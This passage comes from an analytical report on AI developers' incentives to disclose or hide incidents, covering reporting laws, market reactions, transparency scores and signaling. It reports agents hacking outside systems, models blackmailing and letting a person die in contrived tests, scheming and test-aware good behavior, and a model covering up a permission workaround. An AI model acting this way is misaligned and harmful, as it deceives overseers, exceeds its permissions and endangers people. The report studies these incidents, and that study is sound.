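The problem is worse when a duty depends on a risk assessment. If a company has to report only what its assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards to prevent this. They also favor reports at regular intervals, which developers would have to file whether or not they had found anything. Developers could combine cases anonymously in these reports, so that those who searched thoroughly wouldn't be singled out for punishment.

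### GovAI's proposals and the case against broader duties

In September 2026, GovAI recommended that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. This would make most of the year's known cases reportable without anyone having to prove deception or a higher risk of catastrophe.

Three of its recommendations would improve the evidence. Under them, governments would require independent investigations of the most serious cases, specify what data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. Reliable identification might have settled whose agents tried to hack the Canadian archive. An independent investigation could have covered the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a period OpenAI excluded from its outside investigators' work.

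GovAI would also require developers to plan repairs, have regulators check that they made them, and spread the lessons across the industry. It proposes trials of safe harbors, which are legal promises to spare companies some penalties if they report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbors earlier, to overcome developers' reluctance to share information that could increase their legal exposure. It also suggested a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith.

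A safe harbor that protected the company from every claim could deprive victims of compensation. A narrower version would keep the report out of court but leave victims free to sue using logs and other evidence. US law already does this for National Transportation Safety Board accident reports, which plaintiffs can't use in civil suits for damages.

The main objection to broader duties is the volume of reports. If a law had required a near-miss report for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filters flagged, officials would have received over two million reports for each of the company's four break-ins. No sensible law would require that, but the number of reports depends heavily on how a law defines a near miss. The federal definition, a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, still leaves a lot to judgment.

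Companies that fear a fine also tend to report too much. After the EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline in 2018 for reporting breaches, the UK regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week and that roughly a third of the breaches didn't need reporting. Those calls took staff time away from serious cases, but a regulator can dismiss a minor report quickly, whereas it can't investigate a serious incident that nobody reported.

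Broader duties also take up developers' time, often just when their engineers are trying to contain a failure. The brief reports that the states now require take few of a frontier developer's resources, but the root-cause analyses that the federal agencies recommend would take many more. Arnold and Llerena would therefore use a broad definition for brief notices and a narrow one for the more demanding reports.

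Leaks are a more serious concern. A detailed report could describe an unfixed weakness in a model or in software that many companies use, so a government office that collects such reports is an attractive target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it warned the plants that they might have. CISA is now one of the three agencies inviting developers to report AI incidents and near misses.

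## How customers, investors and rivals react

A confidential report to officials does a developer little commercial harm unless it leaks. Once the news is public, customers can cancel contracts, investors can offer less for a stake, and engineers with several job offers can choose another employer. A detailed account may also teach competitors how the company tests and contains its models. A rival that keeps quiet about an identical incident avoids these harms.

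The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, described this first-discloser problem in *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary on Anthropic's disclosure that hackers had used Claude in a large cyberattack. It argued that a company that reports such misuse risks a lower valuation, closer attention from regulators and a damaged reputation, "while its silent competitors go unpunished", but gave no figures for those losses. It also asked whether Anthropic would have different incentives as a listed company, which the company's share offering may soon show.

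### The cost of going first

Suppose two developers each know that their own agents broke into someone's system, but customers don't know about either break-in. If only one developer discloses, it loses $30 million in contracts, $20 million of which goes to its rival. If both disclose, customers have no safer supplier to switch to, so each developer loses only $10 million.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival discloses |
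|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | Loses $30 million | Loses $10 million |
| Developer stays silent | Loses nothing | Gains $20 million |

The developer is $30 million better off staying silent, whatever its rival does. The two companies would not want to agree to disclose together, because both do better when both stay silent. Their silence harms customers and the owners of the hacked systems.

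A rival's disclosure can make hiding an incident more expensive than disclosing it, because journalists and customers then ask every other developer whether it has had a similar one. Suppose a developer loses $90 million if it is caught hiding an incident and $10 million if it discloses. If its rival is silent and the chance of exposure is 5%, hiding costs $4.5 million on average. If the rival's disclosure raises that chance to 40%, hiding costs $36 million on average. Disclosure is cheaper once the chance of exposure passes about 11%.

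The disclosures of 2026 fit this only in part. Anthropic published soon after OpenAI, but Google stayed publicly silent for weeks, so Google either thought exposure was unlikely or expected it to do little damage.

OpenAI's case shows what the first company to disclose an incident can expect, although OpenAI had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and then publicly asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

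Competitors also reacted quickly. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on July 27, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. Nvidia cited the attack as a reason defenders need models they can run themselves. The attack supported this argument, because the leading US models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the break-in, and the company had used a Chinese model that anyone can download.

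The campaign was partly defensive. Perrigo notes that many people saw the attack as a warning about open models, which may reach the same abilities within months and whose safeguards users can sometimes remove. OpenAI's bad news therefore forced some competitors to defend their own products, rather than simply sending them business.

### Share prices after disclosed and hidden breaches

The best measurements of how markets react come from ordinary cyberattacks, which are common and often hit listed companies. Amir, Levi and Livne studied 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015 in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018). They counted an attack as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. They compared each company's share price with the overall market, starting one trading day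 before the news came out.

| How the attack became known | Attacks | Price change after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| An outsider found an attack that the company had withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider found it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

A company worth $10 billion would lose $72 million in market value in the 30 days after disclosing an attack, and $356 million in the 30 days after the discovery of an attack it had withheld. Only the falls for withheld attacks were statistically significant. On this evidence, investors barely react when a company reports its own breach, which undercuts the idea that markets severely punish candor.

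The withheld attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, so the companies that withheld them would probably have lost more than 0.72% by speaking up. Among the few companies that published a damage estimate, withheld attacks cost an average of 1.81% of the company's market value and disclosed ones 0.62%. With only 32 companies, that gap could be due to chance. When Amir and colleagues adjusted for reported damage, withheld attacks still cost about 1.5 percentage points more over three days than disclosed ones. This suggests that investors also punished the silence itself, but the adjusted comparison rests on only 38 attacks.

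The sample also leaves out breaches that stayed hidden, for which companies faced no market penalty. Outsiders are more likely to notice an attack that hurts many customers, so the 47 discovered cases may be unusually bad.

Amir and colleagues applied Dye's theory to these price changes to work out how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. Under the theory, a company discloses when doing so would lower its value by less than staying silent would. Investors mark down a silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack.

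If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company will admit, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the 3.56% fall for withheld attacks gives 40%. By this estimate, managers disclose the worst losses they are willing to admit only when investors already see about a 40% chance that the company is hiding something. This rough estimate rises to 45% with three-day prices and 69% with the companies' own damage estimates, and it could be as low as 20% if losses are not spread evenly.

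One company's disclosure can make outsiders more suspicious of its rivals, which helps explain the first-discloser problem. Before July 2026, few outsiders would have put the chance that Google's or Anthropic's test agents had hacked a real company anywhere near 40%, but after OpenAI's statement a well-informed observer might have.

In a study of cyberattacks, companies that disclosed them were followed by an average of 14 financial analysts, against 10 for companies that withheld them. The disclosing companies were also more often in high-tech industries, which the researchers treat as a sign of greater exposure to lawsuits, though they concede that such companies may just be better at finding breaches. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the three researchers wrote that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack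 immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits.

A company's share price may not reflect the full effect of an incident. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market reacted only briefly to news of a company's first hack, but that changes in company policies lasted up to five years.

### Why a break-in by an AI agent is different

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's paying customers lost no data. They therefore had less reason to leave than the customers of a hacked company, who often lose something. An agent that attacks strangers unprompted may still frighten people more than a familiar kind of theft. Some buyers may also see the attack as evidence of a powerful model, so the news can benefit the developer commercially.

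Share prices also can't show how investors reacted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, because neither company had publicly traded shares at the time. Google's parent and Meta did, but large companies' shares often move by more than 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. Even the average fall across 143 disclosed breaches can't be distinguished from zero, so the price change after a single Google announcement won't reveal much.

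*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed that kind of risk. A general warning in an annual report may therefore protect a company's share price with little effort, which would explain why so many companies now include one.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the filings that US-listed companies make for investors. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from before and after, the company never listed the relevant type of risk. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

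AI models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with a human on a sample. The pattern makes commercial sense. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers can bring lawsuits and lost sales, so investors hear about it. If AI weakens the press, no particular person can make the company pay for the damage.

### Customers and the public after July 2026

Nobody has yet isolated an effect of the July to October 2026 disclosures on any developer's customers, revenue, usage or funding. The four companies disclosed within about two months of each other, so there is no unaffected competitor of similar size to compare them with. Customers also switch for other reasons, such as price. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese open models for some of their work because those models cost 60% to 90% less, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI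 isn’t invited*.

Opinion polls come closest to measuring these reactions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of three points, so the monthly rise could be noise. In October, 64% told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

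Even a real rise in concern would be hard to attribute to the incidents. Most respondents to the September poll had also followed news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Concern was growing long before that. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew figures in IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*.

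The polls cover the industry as a whole, which may well share the damage. According to IPS Journal, public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led Germany to close all its nuclear plants. If the public reacts to AI in the same way, a developer that discloses loses fewer customers to rivals than the example above assumes, because the rivals look no safer. That weakens the first-discloser problem, but it also gives every company a reason to hope that the others keep quiet.

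### Late system cards

Competition also affects routine publication, when there has been no incident. A system card takes time to write, and a company that delays a finished model's release until the card is ready gives rivals extra weeks to catch up.

Several model cards in 2025 came late. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent on February 2 and published the card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published a short card on April 16. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card about six weeks later, after researchers at rival companies had criticized xAI for not publishing one. OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1, released in April, because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

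The company itself decides whether to call a model "experimental" or "not frontier", and though these descriptions may be fair, people were using the models before their system cards came out. A late card can also delay reports of misbehavior, since OpenAI has admitted that it often saved such cases for system cards.

Developers have had a weaker commercial reason to publish reports late since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring them to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A developer can more easily delay a release until its report is ready if its rivals must do the same. However, the law sets only a minimum and leaves companies wide discretion over how much detail to give.

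### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured openness more broadly since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 items of information, from the sources of training data to the effects of a released model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described that edition as the current one.

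Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the scoring. The researchers replaced many items and made others harder to satisfy, so an unchanged company could have lost points. Some of the 2024 rise also came from the method, because companies could submit new information directly that year. But a few companies have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the highest scorers.

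Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic, which had prepared one in 2024, did not submit one. Its score fell by only five points, while OpenAI's fell by 14 and Meta's by 29. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Wider use of AI probably explains much of that increase, but outsiders had less information about a larger number of failures.

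Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's summary emphasizes each company's priorities more than industry-wide incentives. The gap between IBM's score of 95 and xAI's 14 supports that reading. But a shared incentive would explain why the five competitors scored close together, and IBM isn't competing with them for the same customers.

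Who the customers are seems to matter. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a possible reason in its theory of everyday AI errors. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, and the AI provider is affected only through the fee the agency is willing to pay. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest too little in safety. The theory doesn't cover disclosure, but a business that bears the damage from a model's mistakes has good reason to ask about them before it signs a contract, while consumers rarely ask.

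### Trade secrets, misuse and commercial motives

Companies usually justify withholding information by saying that rivals could copy it or criminals could use it. The kinds of information they withhold provide a partial test of these explanations. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

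Developers plausibly keep quiet about data and computing power to protect trade secrets, since those details would help a competitor estimate costs and copy methods. A list of training sources can also attract lawsuits, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Fear of misuse explains very little of this silence, because information such as how many people use a chatbot for homework doesn't help criminals.

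The misuse argument is much stronger for dangerous abilities and unpatched flaws, such as the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used. But it justifies only delaying publication of the technical details, not withholding whether a break-in happened or how many there were.

Trade secrets are an even weaker excuse for silence about incidents. Google could have announced three break-ins without revealing anything about how it builds Gemini. Its eventual explanation, that its safety checks had worked, was closer to hacked companies' claims that a breach was immaterial. Hugging Face, which had an interest in preventing a second attack, asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

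## Publishing alarming research to show that a company is careful

Developers sometimes publish bad news that no victim, journalist or law would have forced out of them. They may do it to look careful, on the theory that the same candor would do a careless company too much harm. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the logic through employers who can't see how able their applicants are. Employers can learn something from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to earn. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would find the act too difficult or damaging.

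### What publishing costs a careful and a careless developer

Suppose that publishing an alarming test result earns any developer 25 points of trust from customers, officials and job applicants, but also prompts questions. A careful developer loses 10 points in dealing with them, because it has already studied the problem and can answer. A careless developer loses 40, because the questions would delay its next release and expose other problems it had ignored. The careful developer gains 15 points overall by publishing, while the careless one would lose 15, so only the careful one publishes. Outsiders can therefore reasonably treat publication as evidence of care.

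Suppose that a frightening result also attracts buyers and investors, who take danger as a sign of power. If that publicity cuts the careless developer's cost to 15, that developer gains 10 by publishing. Both developers then publish, so outsiders can't tell from publication which one is careful.

Readers who notice this will give publishers less credit. If half of all developers are careful, and the benefit of publishing is proportional to the chance that a publisher is careful, two-thirds of careless developers would still publish. Publication would then raise a reader's estimate that a developer is careful only from 50% to 60%. Whether alarming research works as a signal therefore depends on how much the publicity is worth to a careless company, which nobody has measured.

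### Blackmail in a simulated office

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report that included an unflattering test. The model played an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers had left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually threatened to reveal the affair (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic reported blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared the model's values.

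Anthropic also published Apollo Research's advice against using an early version of Opus 4, even inside the company. Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found that this version schemed more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Anthropic executives acknowledged the behavior and said it justified further study, but insisted that the finished model was safe.

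A month later Anthropic ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

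*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* concedes that contrived scenarios can take hundreds of attempts to build and barely resemble real use, but argues that similar rates of misbehavior in every major developer's models point to a real phenomenon. The similarity could also come from the scenario, since any model given only two options will often choose the worse one. Anthropic's follow-up gives some reason for concern. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

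Headlines omitted most of these qualifications. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaced the fictional engineer with the model's makers, although the article mentions the artificial setup. The article also credits Anthropic with releasing the full safety report alongside the model.

### Scheming at OpenAI and cover-ups at Anthropic

OpenAI and Apollo published a study in September 2025 of what they call scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They looked for covert acts, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, in more than 180 test situations, and found some in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

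The researchers also reported that the retrained models recognized more often that they were being tested, and that this recognition itself made covert acts less likely, so part of the improvement may disappear when nobody is testing. TechCrunch's headline called the research on deliberately lying models "wild". The study was both good and bad news for OpenAI, because it showed a problem together with a partial remedy.

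Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company announced on April 7, 2026, is unusually frank about the model's misbehavior. One section describes how the model covered up a way around its permissions, and another how it covered up having seen the correct answer to a task. A third describes attempts to measure whether the model knew it was being tested when it hadn't written so. Such silent awareness would weaken the card's reassuring results, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

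*Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), an AFP report on the launch published in The Star, covers the model's hacking skills at length but doesn't mention the cover-ups. If other coverage was similar, the result most likely to impress buyers got the most press attention.

Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic later linked the blackmail to online stories about evil AI and found that rewarding safe answers was not enough to fix it. An explanation a year later is less exciting than the original result, so a company interested only in attention would have had little reason to fund it.

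### What alarming research does to trust

Nobody has measured whether these publications made people trust Anthropic or OpenAI more. The closest evidence is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how articles change readers' views of AI. One group of 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks, one of which was apparently Anthropic's own account of the blackmail tests.

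Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. The data fit a change in the first view about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in the second 37 times better. Readers did not hold developers noticeably more responsible for harm than before.

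The result on safety testing is less reliable than it looks. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of what they read. The question about society was the same both times. Hou and colleagues also did not ask about any particular company, and a reader could distrust the industry's tests while thinking better of the company that published the bad results. Still, a developer can't count on winning public trust by publishing such research.

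### Danger as advertising

Critics have a simpler explanation, that warnings of danger help sell AI. Jacobin's Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction haven't hurt business, because a machine that could destroy everyone also looks worth a huge investment. Serazio makes much the same point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

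The launch of Mythos Preview is the best test of this claim. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave access only to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. That week, the heads of the largest US banks discussed the model with the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman, a kind of attention that few advertising campaigns get.

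Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the launch "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman was criticizing a competitor, and Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model rather than charging them that amount, although free use also wins customers.

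Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of presenting dangerous products in cute cartoons. But he also called the restricted program "a big deal, and really necessary", because he expected freely downloadable models to catch up at finding bugs within about six months (Platformer, *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

Some skeptics tested the claims themselves. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which eight existing open models all found a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. Fort had given them the relevant piece of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole operating system. His result shows that cheaper models could find the flaw when given that code, but not that they would have found it unaided.

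In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, objects that Anthropic soon added safeguards and sold a version to everyone. He compares this to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. Several people behind that decision went on to found Anthropic. The later release does not by itself prove bad faith, since Anthropic had presented the restriction as a head start for defenders. By then, however, the product was already famous because people feared it.

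Anthropic also lost sales because of the model's dangers. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced the public version, Claude Fable 5, off the market for most of June over security concerns. SAN reports that a government order barred foreign nationals from using it and that Anthropic complied by suspending access for all customers. Officials may have acted on their own assessment rather than on Anthropic's publicity, but a company that publicizes a model's dangers can't limit the alarm to buyers.

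OpenAI faced the same suspicion in July over its announcement about Hugging Face. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team". He says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running models with reduced safeguards, poor containment and too little monitoring. Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, thought the announcement made both companies look too good, since OpenAI could show off its model's power while appearing responsible.

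The idea that OpenAI staged the attack is much weaker. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Forlini found no evidence of staging and cites reports that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton calls the theory ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and drawn in law enforcement. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but that doesn't change the facts he cites.

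There is good evidence for Hutchins's complaint about the presentation, although a company that uses an incident to sell something may also be honestly alarmed by it. OpenAI ended its announcement by inviting security teams to apply for access to its models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the attack highlighted how good those models were at cybersecurity, although he added that the company took the incident "very seriously". In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short one.

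Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the marketing theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk in 2013, years before Anthropic existed, and some employees have given up large sums to leave and warn the public. This is strong evidence that the worry is sincere, but sincere warnings can also attract customers, so it doesn't settle whether publishing shows care.

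Critics also say that Amodei's warnings turned the public against AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are good advertising. In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), he replied that the cause was a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, and that no "glitzy marketing campaign" would cure it. Both criticisms can be right if business buyers admire a powerful model while the public dislikes it. According to Fortune (2026), both Amodei and Altman had softened their predictions about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares. Executives who thought that alarm always raised the share price would have done the opposite, although fear of unemployment is probably worse advertising than fear of hackers.

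### The penalty for looking

Alarming research can also fail to show that a developer is careful, because careful developers have more of it. Suppose two developers' models each have 20 dangerous habits. One developer's tests catch 12 and the other's catch two, and both publish everything they find. A reader who counts the findings will think the better-tested model is six times as dangerous.

If, in the earlier example, a developer also loses 1.5 to bad headlines for each finding it publishes, the careful developer loses 18 for its 12 findings, on top of the original 10. The careless developer loses only 3 more for its two findings.

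| Situation | Careful developer's gain from publishing | Careless developer's gain | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger doesn't attract buyers | 25 − 10 = 15 | 25 − 40 = −15 | Only the careful one |
| Danger attracts buyers | 25 − 10 = 15 | 25 − 15 = 10 | Both |
| Danger attracts buyers and each finding costs 1.5 | 25 − 28 = −3 | 25 − 18 = 7 | Only the careless one |

In the last row, anyone who took publication as a sign of care would mistake the careless developer for the careful one. The careful developer could publish a few of its findings, but its report would then look like the careless developer's.

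Anthropic suffered some of this penalty over the blackmail test. For a month in 2025, only Claude had a reputation for blackmail, because only Anthropic had published such a test. The June study showed that competitors' models did nearly the same, yet Palat's 2026 headline still concerned Claude. Disclosing details can also make a company easier to criticize. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* attacks a demonstration in which Mythos exploited flaws in the Firefox browser, and it draws its strongest points from Anthropic's own system card. The card disclosed that the test used part of the browser without its usual defenses, and that an older Claude model had found the flaws.

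Readers may also distrust a developer that reports finding no problems, but only in general terms, whereas they can quote a published failure word for word.

Testing every developer's models in the same way removes much of the penalty for publishing alarming results. Anthropic's June 2025 study did this, although Anthropic was testing its competitors' models. Its own model tied for the worst blackmail rate, which makes it less likely that the company rigged the comparison. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, so neither had to rely only on its own account.

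### Telling care from marketing

Outside replication helps most with claims about how powerful a model is, because companies benefit from exaggerating them. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that 99% of them were still unfixed and that the company had not said how many had been validated. Publishing the details before the flaws were fixed would have helped criminals, so outsiders could not check the claim when it was attracting the most attention. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its descriptions of some of the unfixed flaws. Once the company publishes a description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the description by April.

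Replication is better evidence that a result is true than that the company is careful, since a careless company can also publish true results. A better test of care is whether publishing the result helps the company sell its model. A bank may well want a model that finds software flaws, but not one that hides what it has done, so the sections on cover-ups in the Mythos card are much better evidence of care than the announcement that the model was too dangerous to release. Publishing Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Opus 4 didn't help sales either, though it was easier for Anthropic to publish because the company was selling a later version.

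A company can also commit itself before it knows the result. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts theories of military signaling to governments that compete over AI, and its distinctions also apply to companies. A government can accept a loss up front, accept losses over time, accept a loss that it can later reduce, or bind itself with a promise that would be damaging to break. Publishing one alarming study is an up-front loss, and good publicity lets the company recover some of it. Deadlines that apply to every finding, like the ones OpenAI adopted in September, are closer to a binding promise, because the company can't wait to see whether a result is flattering. The deadlines are voluntary, though, so OpenAI would risk only embarrassment by breaking them.

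OpenAI had made an earlier commitment of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to develop further without new safeguards. One trigger is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Newton reported that safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached that level, but OpenAI did not answer when he asked. It could have argued that one break-in does not amount to "many" systems. The framework's wording left that judgment to OpenAI, which had the most to lose from it.

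OpenAI made one useful promise before it knew the outcome of its review. In July, it told Fortune (2026) that it would publicly release a technical report once the review was complete, and it did so in August. But it had made no promise about which weeks its outside investigators would examine, so it could still narrow their work.

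## Publicizing or hiding risks to shape regulation

Lawmakers hear the same warnings about AI as customers do, so a developer can use those warnings to influence the rules it will have to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for binding regulation of AI, and critics accuse him of frightening governments into handicapping his competitors. By contrast, tobacco and chemical companies hid evidence of harm for decades when it might have led governments to restrict their products.

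### When each strategy pays

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from an increase in its own costs if the increase hurts its competitors more. A mandatory safety test costing $50 million a year would ruin a startup with revenue of $40 million but barely affect a developer with revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in the summer of 2026. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company gets officials to write or enforce rules mainly for its own benefit.

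Arguments from self-interest alone rarely persuade a legislature. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, used bans on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States to explain how self-interested groups benefit from other people's moral arguments. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers were closed that day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while serving both groups. In AI, safety researchers could play the role of the Baptists and large developers that of the bootleggers, although some of the researchers may work for the developers.

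A company may also ask for rules because it expects worse ones otherwise. Suppose a favorable rule would cost a developer $50 million and a harsh rule $600 million. If lawmakers act while the developer keeps quiet about a danger, the two rules are equally likely. If the developer publicizes the danger and proposes its own rule, the chance of getting the favorable one rises to 80%. Where lawmakers had no plans to act, suppose a warning creates a 40% chance that they pass a rule. The table also shows the case where the favorable rule earns the developer a net $200 million by taking business from rivals.

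| Would lawmakers act without a warning? | Effect of the favorable rule on the developer | Average result of keeping quiet | Average result of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Loses $50 million | Nothing | Loses $64 million |
| No | Gains $200 million | Nothing | Gains $16 million |
| Yes | Loses $50 million | Loses $325 million | Loses $160 million |
| Yes | Gains $200 million | Loses $200 million | Gains $40 million |

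When no rules are on the way, a developer that cares only about money will warn lawmakers about a danger only if it hopes regulation will burden its rivals. Once rules are coming, warning them is profitable whether or not rivals suffer, so it is hard to infer the developer's motive from a call for regulation. Such a developer has the most reason to hide a danger when lawmakers are inactive, it holds the only evidence, and it sees no way to use a new rule against competitors.

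### Sacks against Anthropic

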